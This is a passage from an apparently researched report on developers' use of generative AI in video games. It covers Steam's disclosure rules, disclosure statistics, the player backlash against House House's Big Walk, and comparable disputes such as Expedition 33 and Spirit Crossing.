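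Cook expected any AI policy to alienate a third of the judges immediately, because the IGF no longer has a single community with shared views on AI. Other competitions have settled the question in opposite ways. BAFTA, the British film, television and games academy, will honour the final artistic result in its 2027 games awards "regardless of the tools utilized", according to WN Hub (2026). House House's use of a chatbot would therefore not be an obstacle there.

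A compromise is also possible. IFComp, a yearly interactive fiction contest, changed its *Rules for the Competition* in 2026 after community comments. Humans must now create everything players see or read, but authors may make limited use of generative AI during development. A shadow-culling patch would probably pass, since players see only its effect on the frame rate. The 19 jurors could not accept that rule without giving up their claim that code is no exception.

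## What Steam and other stores require developers to disclose

House House told the Independent Games Festival about its chatbot use but put no notice on *Big Walk*'s Steam page. On the game's FAQ page, the studio said that Steam "does not request disclosure of code or chatbot usage". That is a fair reading of the form developers now fill in, but it fits less well with Valve's guide to the form, which still lists code.

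### What Valve asks

Developers have to complete a questionnaire before Valve will review a game or its store page. According to Valve's guide, *Content Survey*, the first part covers general content and generates age ratings, the second covers sexual and violent material, and the third covers generative AI.

The AI part begins with a yes-or-no question. As GosuGamers quotes it, Valve wants to know whether the developer used generative AI to make content for the game, and it counts the store page as well as the game itself. A developer who answers yes then separates two kinds of content:

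- Pre-generated content is anything the developer made with AI before players got the game, such as a painted background or a translated script.
- Live-generated content is anything an AI system produces while somebody is playing, such as the replies of a character who can chat freely.

For both kinds, the developer promises Valve that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing and that it matches its marketing. For live generation, the developer must also describe the guardrails that keep the system from producing illegal material, because Valve cannot inspect the output in advance. Valve currently refuses live-generated sexual content in adult-only games.

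The developer also writes a statement about the AI use, which Valve displays on the store page (GamingOnLinux, 2026). The statement can be as vague or as detailed as the developer likes. In *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, the Japanese reporter 松本 (2026) found no store filter that hides games with these statements, though a programmer released a browser extension in February 2026 that makes the statements easier to spot.

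Valve's staff compare the answers with the game and its store page before release. After they approve both, a developer who wants to change an answer has to contact Steam Support and explain what is different.

### How the rule changed between 2023 and 2026

Valve first treated generative AI as a copyright problem. In mid-2023 a small developer complained on Reddit that Valve had repeatedly rejected a game containing "fairly obviously AI-generated" material, on the grounds that the developer did not own the necessary rights. TechPowerUp reported that Valve had taken over a week to reach its latest decision, although it had approved the developer's earlier games within a day or two. The developer suspected that Valve had no standard approach.

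Valve published a disclosure rule in January 2024, when it added the AI section to its survey. It would now accept most games made with generative AI if the developer disclosed the use and, as PCGamesInsider.biz's *Valve has updated its Steam AI content policy* reported, promised that nothing in the game was illegal or infringing. The original rule covered code. GameSpot's *Game Developers Will Need To Disclose AI Use On Steam* listed code next to art as an example of pre-generated content, and a summary by Sweden's intellectual property office (PRV), *New rules for AI-generated games on the STEAM platform*, mentioned graphics, code and gameplay.

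But developers may not have reported code often. A reader on the forum Hacker News noticed that an early analysis of the disclosures had no category for code, even though Valve's policy required developers to disclose it.

Valve rewrote the form in January 2026. It said the section was about AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", and listed artwork, sound, narrative and localisation as examples, followed by "etc." Valve acknowledged that many development environments now have AI tools built in, and wrote that "efficiency gains" from these tools were "not the focus of this section".

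### Did Big Walk need a notice?

House House used chatbots mostly for research. A chatbot's explanation that a programmer only reads is not content in the game, so Valve has no obvious reason to want it disclosed on a store page.

The copied snippets are harder to classify. Some of that code, heavily modified, is in every copy of *Big Walk*, so it ships with the game. Whether players consume it is debatable, since they never read the shadow fix but do see a smoother sunset because of it. The examples on the 2026 form favour the studio, because Valve named code in 2024 and left it out this time. "Etc." leaves the list open, but Valve probably wouldn't have dropped "code" if it had wanted to keep asking about it.

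Valve's guide, however, still defines pre-generated content as anything "(art/code/sound/etc) created with the help of AI tools during development". Read literally, that includes even a snippet of code that a programmer later reworked. The guide is undated and lacks the language that Valve added to the form in January 2026, so it probably reflects the older rule. A developer who read only the guide would still conclude that Valve wanted AI-assisted code to be disclosed.

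Valve did not exempt generated code in the new passage either. It wrote about tools built into development environments, whereas House House described using chatbots, which may well have been separate programs. Valve's phrase "not the focus" is also weaker than a statement that developers need not disclose something. News sites described the exemption more firmly than Valve had. PC Gamer wrote that the tools outside the requirement "presumably" included coding helpers. 80 Level gave the example of a developer who used ChatGPT to check code. Slashdot's *Valve Has 'Significantly' Rewritten Steam's Rules* went further and said that Valve had explicitly excluded code assistants. Even that summary refers to the assistants rather than the code they write, which is a slightly different matter.

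Valve's current form doesn't mention generated code, but its guide does, and neither explicitly exempts it. House House was entitled to rely on the form, since that is the document developers fill in, but the studio's statement that Steam "does not request" such disclosure is more definite than Valve's text. The studio has not said when it completed the survey, and a store page can go up long before a game is finished. If it did so before January 2026, it would have answered under the older rule and might have needed to update its answer once it started copying snippets.

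Big Walk's developer could also have volunteered that it used AI for code. Among games with an AI disclosure, 16% report using AI for code, according to a count 松本 describes, so a good number of developers mention it whether or not they have to.

### Stores that ask about code, and stores that don't ask

The online store itch.io, popular with hobbyists and very small studios, has asked about code directly. When it introduced its AI disclosure in November 2024, creators who said they had used AI could specify whether they had used it to generate graphics, sound, text and dialogue, or code. Answering was compulsory for people selling asset packs, which are collections of ready-made parts for other developers' games. *Big Walk* is not sold on itch.io, but the code category would clearly have covered House House's shadow fix.

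Itch.io also does more with developers' answers than Valve does. *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026) reports that Itch.io recently added an AI filter for shoppers and is removing low-quality AI games. Its quality guidelines have included a clause against AI spam for over two years.

*Big Walk* is also sold for PlayStation 5, Nintendo Switch 2 and, through Apple's store, the Mac. By late 2025 none of the big console makers had introduced a public AI notice like Steam's, and House House explained its silence only in relation to Steam. A notice on Steam would not have reached console buyers unless the press reported it. The studio's own website was the only place it could tell all its customers at once, and it eventually did.

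### Enforcement and the Saber Interactive case

Valve can check some of a developer's answers by looking at the game. A reviewer may recognise a generated picture, but cannot tell whether a person wrote a line of dialogue and does not see how a programmer wrote the code. Valve mostly has to trust what the developer says about dialogue and code.

In August 2026, a writer claimed that the game company Saber Interactive had replaced them with ChatGPT. The game's Steam page carried no AI notice at the time. If ChatGPT did write text for the game, the case was far clearer than *Big Walk*'s, because narrative is one of the examples on Valve's form. Yet Valve's checks before release had not led to a notice, and a promise to add one came only after someone with inside knowledge made the claim.

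Customers can report a game to Valve for legal violations or other problems, and Valve's staff assess the reports. The guide does not mention a penalty for failing to disclose AI use. A company that discloses late may therefore lose little except goodwill, which it would also have risked by disclosing on time.

Developers can also make the mistake of disclosing more than the rules require. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI* discusses a remake that carries an AI notice even though its makers described the finished content as human-crafted. The game apparently did not need the notice under the 2026 wording, so a careful company can end up with a label that a careless one avoids.

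### Counting the disclosures

In October 2026, 49.9% of new Steam games disclosed generative AI, up from 1.7% in January 2024. Many news sites repeated these figures, which come from a single Reddit user. According to 松本, the user counted the AI flags in Steam's data for about 63,600 games released since the start of 2024. 3DM's *2026年10月Steam新作AI内容比例升至49.9%* (2026) warned that the count depends on what developers declared and that nobody had tested the games themselves.

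GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, a separate count by a games database, gives broadly similar results.

| Release period | Reddit count | GaugeDB |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| 2026 so far | 40.1% | 41.0% |

The Reddit figure for 2026 stops around the end of October, while GaugeDB's total runs later. The gap in the earlier years may come partly from adult games, which GaugeDB leaves out because it cannot access their store pages without a Steam account. Adult games would explain the difference only if they disclosed AI use much more often than other games.

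The trend continued in November. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reported that 2,790 of that month's releases, or 53%, had an AI disclosure.

The January 2024 figure is a poor starting point because Valve introduced the question that month, and many of the games released in January had probably passed review before their developers had to answer it. October 2025, at 26.4%, is a better one. The share nearly doubled over the following year, even though Valve narrowed the rule partway through.

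The share of games made with some AI is almost certainly higher than the share whose developers disclose it. Some hide their use, and others, like House House, believe Valve does not require them to disclose it. *Big Walk* counts as a game without AI in all these figures.

However, the count combines very different games. Of those that disclose AI use, 63% used it for art and 30% for text or translation, but 8% used it only on the store page. A developer who generated one promotional image counts the same as one who generated nearly everything. Simon Carless (2026), in *The hidden AI signifier in Next Fest*, a newsletter about how players find games, cautioned against simply adding up the public disclosures.

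The figure also measures what developers release rather than what people play. Among 2026 releases, 47% of those with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, compared with only 14% of those with at least 1,000. *Big Walk* is one of the popular games, so a notice on it would have been much more unusual than the headline figure suggests. Among games with at least 50 reviews, those that disclosed AI averaged 77% positive reviews, compared with 83% for the rest. The games could be worse, or players could be marking them down for the label, and the count doesn't show which.

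### Tim Sweeney's case against labels

Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, thinks game stores should not label AI use. In November 2025 he argued that the labels make no sense there because AI would be involved in nearly all future production, and joked that stores might as well make developers disclose their brand of shampoo. He thought the labels did make sense at art exhibitions, where authorship matters, and in marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to know what rights they are getting. By October 2026 he was comparing AI statements to "mandatory political essays", as McFerran's site Steam Hype reported. Epic runs a store that competes with Steam, so Sweeney has a commercial reason to criticise Valve's rules.

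Ayi Sanchez, an artist at Valve, replied to the 2025 remarks by comparing the label to a food ingredient list. Many developers seem to agree. In a survey by the trade site GamesIndustry.biz, 88.4% of games workers wanted Valve to require developers to declare any use of generative AI, according to PC Gamer. That rule would be much broader than the current one and would have applied to House House.

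Sweeney's prediction is a better argument against that broad rule than against Valve's current one. If programmers at nearly every studio consult a chatbot at some point, a label for any AI use will appear on nearly every game and won't help anyone choose between them. Steam's narrower label, by contrast, is absent from about half of new games and the great majority of popular ones.

The complaint about political essays is weaker. Valve asks developers to describe what they did, not to give an opinion about it. But developers know that some customers will punish them for an honest answer, which is presumably what bothers Sweeney.

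### The cancelled Steam Next Fest

Steam Next Fest is a regular event at which players try free demos of upcoming games. On 30 November, Valve announced in *An update on February 2027 Next Fest* (2026) that it was cancelling the next edition to make time for improvements. Aurum (2026) reported in *Steam Next Fest February 2027 Cancelled by Valve* that the event would have run from 22 February to 1 March and that developers had already started registering. Valve hopes to bring the event back in June.

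The reasons it gave all concerned volume, and it did not mention AI. The growing number of games, demos and add-ons had caused "significant delays" in its reviews. It also needed to rework how the festival presents so many games, and new developers were waiting longer than usual to join Steam.

Stephanie Valentine (2026) made that connection in *Valve cancels February 2027 Steam Next Fest*, writing that the cancellation followed weeks of frustration among independent developers over AI-generated submissions. The growth in new games on Steam, from 2,153 in November 2025 to 5,253 a year later, gives the inference some support. If about 26.4% of the November 2025 games disclosed AI, the same share as in the month before, the increase divides roughly as follows.

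| | November 2025 | November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosed | about 570 | 2,790 | about 2,220 |
| No AI disclosed | about 1,580 | 2,463 | about 880 |
| All new games | 2,153 | 5,253 | 3,100 |

Games that disclosed AI would account for a little over 70% of the growth. A larger study compatibly put their share of the growth in monthly releases at 60 to 90%, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*. But a disclosure doesn't prove that a game would not exist without AI, and the number of games with no disclosure also rose by more than half. Some of those may have used AI for code, which would let a developer finish sooner without having to disclose it on Steam.

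At an event for developers in South Korea in October, a member of Valve's Steam business team acknowledged the problem of low-quality games at Next Fest but preferred improving the store to restricting who can sell there, 松本 reports. Valve compares developers' survey answers about AI with their games during its reviews, so the review backlog makes careful checks of those answers less likely.

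## How players responded in reviews, refunds and sales

The protest against *Big Walk* on Steam was large for one day and much smaller the next, and most reviewers recommended the game on both days. The daily counts come from *『Big Walk』デバッグへのAI使用公表でSteamに低評価相次ぐ。一方、批判は行き過ぎとの声* (失野, 2026), a report for a Japanese games news site.

| Date | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
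| 10 November | 366 | 426 | 54% |
| 11 November | 130 | 652 | 83% |
| Both days | 496 | 1,078 | 68% |

For comparison, Vaporlens' *Big Walk Review Summary* (2026) counted 1,120 reviews in the first half-day after the August release, 86% of them positive. This is a rough baseline because launch-day players also complained about crashes and voice-chat settings that the studio may have since fixed. Still, by 11 November new reviews were almost as favourable as at launch. The next day, GamesRadar+'s *Ex-Gears of War lead says Big Walk AI critics "need to get..."* reported that the game's reviews were recovering.

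### How Steam turns reviews into a rating

A Steam review is a thumbs up or a thumbs down with some text. Only people with the game in their Steam account can post one, so console players and people who had only read about the dispute could not. Steam shows an overall rating and a rating for the last 30 days. It generally labels a game "Very Positive" if at least 80% of its reviews are positive, "Mostly Positive" for 70–79%, "Mixed" for 40–69% and "Mostly Negative" for 20–39%.

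Two bad days can therefore lower the recent rating while barely changing the overall one. Suppose *Big Walk* had 20,000 reviews before the disclosure, 86% of them positive, and was getting 50 new ones a day in the same proportion. The reviews of 10 and 11 November would lower its overall rating to just under 85% and its recent rating to about 77%, or "Mostly Positive". The starting totals are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any game with many thousands of reviews.

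Many buyers make allowances for such dips. In *Will fewer people buy your Steam game due to player reviews?*, Carless (2026) surveyed about 3,800 committed Steam users. A third said they would look very carefully at recent reviews that were worse than the overall rating. Another 47% said they might check them but understood that players sometimes have short-term complaints. About a fifth said they would be less likely to buy a game with an overall rating below "Very Positive", but *Big Walk*'s rating probably never fell that low.

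Valve describes a review bomb as many players using reviews to voice their unhappiness and lower a game's score. Since 2019 it has used software to look for unusual surges in reviews, which its staff then examine. If they decide that the reviews have little to do with whether future buyers will enjoy the game, Valve leaves all reviews from that period, including positive ones, out of the score but keeps them on the page. There is no public sign that Valve did this for *Big Walk*, and doing so would have removed twice as many positive reviews as negative ones from the score.

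Surges like this are hard to classify. *Defusing the Bomb* (Ribeiro, 2026) describes software trained to recognise review bombs on Steam and identifies three especially useful signals: a change in what reviewers write about, a change in how often they post, and a concentration of negative reviews. *Big Walk*'s reviews clearly showed the first, but positive reviews outnumbered negative ones even on the worst day. Ribeiro's best model scored 0.67 on a scale where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms, so software alone would be unreliable in a borderline case.

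*Party Animals*, a multiplayer brawler, received a much worse response than *Big Walk*. Its developer announced a $75,000 contest for AI-made videos, and its rating fell from "Very Positive" to "Mostly Negative" in under 24 hours, according to Notebookcheck's *Party Animals hit with Steam review bombing as AI slop*. On *Big Walk*'s worst day, the new reviews alone would have earned it a "Mixed" rating.

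### Objections to the AI use and to the silence

Some players who posted negative reviews liked the game. According to 失野, one reviewer called it well made and best with about four players, but wished House House had disclosed its AI use before release so that buyers could decide whether to give money to a company that uses AI. Another had been enjoying it with friends but now trusted the studio less. Others objected to the AI use itself. 失野 does not say how many reviewers made each complaint, so it is unclear whether using the chatbot or failing to disclose it led to more negative reviews.

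Supportive reviewers thought the backlash had gone too far, pointing out that the studio had used little AI and had used it for debugging. A more critical reviewer saw a contradiction between the studio's support for people fighting AI's harms and its own conduct, but still recommended the game because they thought it was excellent. Two players could therefore agree about the game and the studio's behaviour but vote differently, depending on what they thought a review was for.

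### Refunds and sales

GamesRadar+ mentioned refunds in its headline on 10 November, but there is no public count of how many players requested or received one. Steam's standard policy allows a refund within 14 days of purchase if the buyer has played for less than two hours. Anyone who bought *Big Walk* on release day had owned it for 98 days by then. Most of the people who bought the first million copies were therefore far past the 14-day limit and would have needed Valve to make an exception. New buyers could get refunds easily, but there were probably far fewer of them.

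Vaporlens's estimate of 7,814 copies lost to refunds dates from launch week, three months before the disclosure. Vaporlens seems to treat every negative review from a player with under two hours of play as a likely refund.

The effect on sales is also unknown. The 496 negative reviews amount to about one for every 2,000 copies that Panic sold in the first six days. But only owners can leave reviews, so the reviews exclude anyone who read about the chatbot and decided not to buy the game.

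Analysts often estimate sales from reviews because few developers publish their sales figures. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, fragwyz assumes 30 sales for every review and warns that the results are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The method works best when people review a game because they have just bought it. For these two days, it would give *Big Walk* about 47,000 new sales, which would be far too high if many of the reviewers already owned the game and were joining an argument.

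### What players say they would buy

The same group of Steam users answered questions about AI between 25 June and 2 July 2026. Carless acknowledged in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* that they had signed up through giveaways and were more committed than the average player. Gamereactor gave the full breakdown of their views on buying games with an AI disclosure.

| View of buying a game with an AI disclosure | Share |
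|---|---|
| Absolutely no problem | 23.4% |
| Fine with it | 19.6% |
| Neutral | 25.6% |
| Not "super keen" | 23.3% |
| Would not buy | 8% |

When survey respondents described in their own words which uses of AI they could accept, they named coding about 239 times, twice as often as prototypes and placeholder art. But 56% wanted developers to disclose coding helpers, and only 8% said developers should not have to. Going by these answers, House House used AI in one of the ways players mind least, but without the disclosure most of them want. This is consistent with the reviews from players who enjoyed the game but resented finding out about the AI afterwards.

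These are stated attitudes, which the survey did not compare with actual purchases. By McFerran's figures, the 8% who said they would refuse to buy would have to rule out almost half of the games released on Steam in October. They would also have to notice the label, and only 44% of respondents said they read disclosures in detail, while 45% said they glance at them. Only 17% believed that developers fully disclose the AI in their art and sound, so some players may be judging games by AI use they suspect.

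### Do games with an AI label sell worse?

*AI in Games* (Burton, 2025), a study from the market research firm Game Oracle, compared games that disclosed AI use with those that didn't, using the number of reviews in the first month as a stand-in for sales. It covered 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use. Games with a disclosure averaged four reviews and the others seven, according to Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales*. After Burton adjusted for publisher, developer experience and type of game, the gap was about 53%.

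PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reported Burton's calculation that a hidden cause could explain this gap only if it nearly tripled the odds that a developer used AI and also cut reviews by 22%. A small budget could plausibly do both, since a team that can't pay an artist has a strong reason to generate its pictures and probably can't pay for advertising either. Game Oracle acknowledged that it could not fully measure budgets, marketing or production quality. The 53% is therefore better read as a difference between two groups of games than as the effect of an AI label.

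Burton also found a larger penalty for more accomplished developers and almost none for low-quality games. If that is right, a studio like House House has more to lose from a disclosure than a beginner.

In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) collected 508,192 English-language Steam reviews and compared games that disclosed generative AI with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which a program builds levels or worlds from rules that designers write. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural ones 86.3%.

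Much of that difference came from free games. Only 50.1% of reviews recommended the free AI games, compared with 78.9% for the paid ones. Among paid games, which include *Big Walk*, the gap between AI games and those with procedural generation was eight percentage points. Bazzaz and Cooper still found that AI games had lower odds of being recommended after controlling for price, playtime and whether a game was unfinished. But they did not control for quality, and players who seek out procedural generation may like those games more.

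Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mentioned AI explicitly, and about half of those recommended the game. Bazzaz and Cooper read 600 such reviews closely, deliberately choosing more negative ones. The most common complaint was that AI content looked careless. Complaints about AI-written code were rare and usually came from players who blamed it for bugs. Some reviewers, like some of *Big Walk*'s, enjoyed a game but rejected it to avoid making AI seem normal.

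In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words such as "generative", "soulless" and "stolen". The average rate was 22.3% for games with an AI label and 17.2% for games without one. The uncertainty range for this five-point difference was about minus 3 to plus 13, so the difference could be zero. The comparison group had only 19 games. The word list also included "lazy" and "sloppy", which players use about bad games of every kind, and this may be why the rate for unlabelled games was so high.

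*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026), a working paper by two founders of AI companies, reports a more favourable result. In the subsample they checked, the median game with an AI disclosure had 85.9% positive reviews, which they describe as typical for Steam. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but their result doesn't necessarily contradict Bazzaz and Cooper's, because a median gives each game equal weight, whereas a percentage of all reviews depends heavily on the few games with thousands of them.

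All these studies rely on Steam's labels, so they are weak evidence of how players would respond to an unlabelled use like House House's if they knew about it.

### Slotbound and Vapor World

*Slotbound*, in which players pull a slot machine's lever to summon an army, went on sale on 13 November, three days after House House's disclosure. According to もぐ水 (2026), in *『スロットバウンド*, its solo developer, Optima Arch, had almost no experience and built it in about eight months with AI coding tools. Optima Arch had openly called it an "AI-assisted game" since at least July. GamesRadar+ reported in *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* that the game sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and grossed nearly $1.33 million in its first week, with 91% positive reviews.

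Few games earn that much. Madanamootoo and Alla cite an estimate that only about 300 games grossed over $1 million in 2025, a year with more than 20,000 releases. *Slotbound* had an audience before launch, because its demo was among the most played on Steam in July. Its success shows that a game can disclose heavy AI use and sell very well, even in the week of the *Big Walk* dispute, but not how many more copies it would have sold without the disclosure.

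*Vapor World: Over the Mind* also disclosed its use of AI, and players reviewed it badly. The game is a Soulslike, a demanding action game in the style of *Dark Souls*. More than 100,000 people had added it to their Steam wishlists before the developer, ALIVE Inc, released an unfinished version on 18 August with AI-generated voices and cutscenes. A day later, only 25% of its reviews were positive, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*. One reviewer complained that the AI was "not even subtle". The director, Young Kim, conceded that players who saw a lack of effort were giving "a fair reading of what is on screen".

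That score came without a sales figure for *Vapor World*, so the game can be compared with *Slotbound* on reviews but not on income. Both games carried an AI disclosure, so the label alone cannot explain the difference of 66 percentage points in their reviews. Players of *Vapor World* repeatedly encountered AI voices and cutscenes that they found ugly, while players of *Slotbound* mostly enjoyed the game. The AI-assisted code in *Big Walk* gave players nothing comparable to see or hear.

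## Earlier disputes over AI in games

Wen (2026) writes in *It might be impossible to develop a game without some amount of AI exposure* that the public backlash against AI in games has mainly concerned generated pictures and sound, including store images, background art and dialogue. The dispute over House House's *Big Walk* was unusual because the AI had contributed only to code, but it was not the first of its kind. Five months earlier, the makers of the online game *Spirit Crossing* had faced many of the same complaints.

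### Expedition 33 and the Indie Game Awards

*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* is a role-playing game from Sandfall Interactive, a French studio of about 30 people. It came out in April 2025 and sold more than three million copies in 33 days, according to GamesBeat's *Clair Obscur* (2025). On 26 April a player posted on social media that some of its textures, the images wrapped around objects in the game, appeared to be AI-generated. Engadget's *The Indie Game Awards snatches back two trophies from Clair Obscur* reproduced the post. Screenshots from around that time showed a pillar covered in posters with AI-generated text and pictures, according to The A.V. Club.

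Sandfall replaced the images within five days. PC Gamer's *Indie Game Awards pulls two awards from Clair Obscur* reported that the patch notes called the replaced art a "placeholder texture". A placeholder is a temporary image developers use to test a scene before the real art is ready. ScreenHub's *What local game developers really think about using GenAI artworks as 'placeholders'* reports that Australian developers describe rough placeholders as a normal part of the work, but it also notes an "odd pattern" of big studios leaving generated ones in their games. A generated placeholder is probably easier to overlook than a plain grey square because it can pass for finished art.

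In July, Sandfall co-founder François Meurisse told the Spanish newspaper El País that the studio had used "some AI, but not much". Few people noticed until December, when *Expedition 33* won a record nine prizes at The Game Awards and fans rediscovered the interview, Notebookcheck reported. El País later added a clarification from Sandfall, which a reader quoted in the Hacker News thread *Clair Obscur having its Indie Game Game Of The Year award stripped*. Sandfall said that some team members had briefly tried AI tools in 2022 to make temporary textures, and that its quality checks had missed the ones left in the game.

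The Indie Game Awards are a smaller event run by Six One Indie and have no connection with The Game Awards or the Independent Games Festival (IGF). On 18 December they named *Expedition 33* Game of the Year and best Debut Game, but they withdrew both prizes two days later.

The organisers disqualified *Clair Obscur* because their eligibility rules stated that "games developed using generative AI are strictly ineligible for nomination", and because a Sandfall representative had agreed, when entering the game, that the studio had used none. Sandfall confirmed on the day of the premiere that it had used generative AI. Straw (2025) reported in *Indie Game Awards Disqualifies Clair Obscur* that by then the voting was over and the organisers had recorded the show.

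In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Clair Obscur* (2025), the organisers acknowledged that Sandfall had replaced the textures in a patch and called *Expedition 33* "a wonderful game", but said that it still broke their regulations. Their rule concerned how a studio developed its game, so a later patch could not make it eligible again. The prizes went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*. A rumour soon spread that *Blue Prince* had also used generative AI, but its publisher, Raw Fury, denied it.

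Given that rule, the organisers had little choice, but it is less clear that Sandfall meant to deceive them. The studio had already admitted some AI use to a national newspaper, so it would have been odd to try to hide it from a games award. Whoever entered the game may not have known about the 2022 experiment or thought it counted. The organisers could also have found the interview themselves before the vote.

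Sandfall's director, Guillaume Broche, later said in an interview that the team had tried AI and had not liked it: "It felt wrong." In the interview, quoted in Push Square's *Everything will be made by humans* (2025), he also said that everything in *Expedition 33* was human-made and promised the same of the studio's future games. His claim about *Expedition 33* is true of the patched version, but not of the version Sandfall sold in the first few days after release.

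Some later accounts wrongly claim that The Game Awards also took back its top prize. Crecente (2026) reports in *Clair Obscur* that the game won Game of the Year and four more prizes at the D.I.C.E. Awards in February 2026. It then won Game of the Year at the Game Developers Choice Awards in March and Best Game at the BAFTA Games Awards in April.

*Big Walk* would also have been ineligible under the Indie Game Awards' rule, since "developed using" has no exception for code or for small amounts of AI use. However, House House disclosed its AI use when it entered the IGF, which had no rule against AI use. It is losing votes because of a position that 19 jurors announced after it entered, whereas Sandfall had agreed to the rule under which it lost its prizes.

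### Synthetic voices in ARC Raiders

The online shooter *ARC Raiders* uses generated speech throughout. Its developer, Embark Studios, records actors and trains a text-to-speech program on the recordings so that it can read new lines in their voices. In October 2025, co-founder Stefan Strandberg said that the game also used ordinary recordings and that Embark did not use generative AI for anything else in it. GamingBolt's *ARC Raiders Studio Acknowledges “Really Fair Criticism”* (2026) collected these and later statements.

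Embark said it needed the program mainly because of the game's "ping" system, which lets a player mark an object for teammates and has the character say what it is. Every new item needs its own dialogue, often in several versions. The audio director, Bence Pajor, said the game changed too fast for Embark to call in the actors for every new feature, and that the actors would "go crazy" if they had to read every possible line.

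Embark had never hidden any of this. The studio had used similar technology in an earlier shooter, *The Finals*, and had seen how players reacted. The executive producer, Aleksander Grøndal, said the team knew it was heading into "potential rocky territory". Embark's openness did not prevent complaints, and Push Square listed *ARC Raiders* with *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* and *Battlefield 6* among the games that people had criticised for using AI in 2025.

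In a video that GamingBolt covered on 3 November 2026, Grøndal said there had been "some really fair criticism in there", without specifying which criticisms were fair, and Pajor defended the method. Earlier in the year the design director, Virgil Watkins, had said that Embark did not plan to "open the floodgates" to more generative AI, but the studio had not promised to stop using it. A week after GamingBolt's coverage, House House disclosed a far smaller use of AI, apologised for it and declined to defend the tools.

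The IGF jurors' complaint about training models on people's work without consent applies less clearly to *ARC Raiders*, because Embark recorded actors for that purpose. But the method still affects those actors' work, since without it Embark would have had to book more recording sessions or write fewer lines.

### The redrawn pictures in The Roottrees Are Dead

*The Roottrees Are Dead* began as a free browser game that Jeremy Johnston published on the store itch.io. Players investigate dozens of people and fill in a large family tree. Johnston used the image generator Midjourney to make the pictures, which are central to the puzzles.

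Robin Ward, a developer at the studio Evil Trout, discovered the game while recovering from a broken arm. According to The Verge's feature *How The Roottrees are Dead ditched AI and became a hit*, Ward told Johnston it "should be a bigger deal than it is", but knew it couldn't be because Steam did not allow games with generative AI at the time. The two developers therefore needed new pictures for a commercial version, which the illustrator Henning Ludvigsen made.

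Here AI use led to more paid work for an artist. Johnston's free version showed that the puzzles worked, which gave Ward a reason to invest in a better one. Nobody can tell whether Johnston would have made the game without a cheap source of pictures. Valve has since relaxed its rule, so a developer in Johnston's position could now release the game on Steam with the AI-generated pictures and never hire an illustrator.

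Ward has acknowledged that the new art used the Midjourney images as a reference. An illustrator who works this way draws every line but may keep the pose, clothes or layout of the original. In a puzzle game, the illustrator has an extra reason to keep such details because they can be clues. Players of the Steam version see no generated images, but the new art may retain some of what a model produced.

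House House's ten-line shadow fix raises a similar difficulty, because the studio's programmers heavily rewrote a chatbot's suggestion. Anyone who accepts Ludvigsen's pictures as human work has some reason to accept those ten lines too. A manifesto that Wen describes offers grounds for rejecting both. In it, the game workers' branch of the British union IWGB and other European unions object to generative AI at any stage of development, including early concept art and reference material.

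### Spirit Crossing and Claude

*Spirit Crossing* is a massively multiplayer game about everyday life. Its developer, Spry Fox, previously made *Cozy Grove*. Netflix bought the studio and later let it become independent again, which left Spry Fox with a large, unfinished game and much less money.

In June 2026, while players were testing Spirit Crossing, Spry Fox's co-founder David Edery wrote on its Discord server that the studio's designers and engineers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An account that tracks AI use in games reposted the message. The quailblog post *Spirit Crossing's AI Problem* reproduced it and several other messages the next day, 16 June. The blogger had been enjoying the test but is a self-described staunch opponent of AI, so the quoted messages are better evidence of Spry Fox's position than the commentary around them.

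Edery said, for example, that designers could have Claude quickly make a change across dozens of configuration files instead of editing them by hand. These files hold a game's settings, such as what an item costs or how often something appears. Edery also said that people had made all the art and music and that Spry Fox did not use generative AI "in any way to create content".

By Edery's account, Spry Fox's designers had already decided what to change, and Claude saved them the typing. In House House's shadow example, by contrast, the programmers wrote most of the code but got the idea for a solution from a chatbot. Claude may have changed far more lines in *Spirit Crossing* than a chatbot did in *Big Walk* while supplying less of the thinking behind each one. Edery did not say how the engineers used Claude, so this comparison covers only the designers' work.

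An earlier denial made matters worse for Spry Fox. A player had noticed that the game contained a lot of sparkle symbols, which many AI products use as a logo, and asked support staff whether the studio used generative AI. The community lead replied that the team wrote the dialogue and placed the symbols by hand. When the player asked whether Spry Fox had used generative AI for anything else, the community lead said it had not.

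The blogger suggested three explanations: the community lead did not know about Claude, lied, or did not count Claude as generative AI when designers and engineers used it. The third is quite plausible, because Edery also distinguished "content" from other work. Edery apologised to people who felt misled but insisted that nobody at Spry Fox had said anything false. His claim is hard to reconcile with the support reply unless "generative AI" means only generated content, and the player would not have understood it that way.

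*Spirit Crossing* had no AI notice on Steam. Edery said that Valve did not require one, and House House later made the same argument. He was willing in principle to add a notice anyway, but expected many shoppers to "instantly skip the game" without finding out how little AI the studio had used. The survey of Steam users that Carless ran a few weeks later partly supported this concern, though most respondents were neutral or had no objection.

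Unlike House House, Edery also defended the decision to use AI. Edery wrote that Claude helped employees make a big game with a small studio's resources without exhausting themselves. Edery had taken a salary of $20,000 a year and given most of the company's equity to the other employees. The blogger replied that a studio that cannot afford to make such a game without AI cannot afford to make it.

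According to Edery, people tore the studio "to shreds" online and asked influencers to abandon the game. The blogger stopped playing. *Spirit Crossing* was not yet on sale, so there were no reviews or refunds to count, and it is unclear how many potential customers the game lost.

### How the cases compare

| Game | What AI did | In the released game? | How people found out | Consequence |
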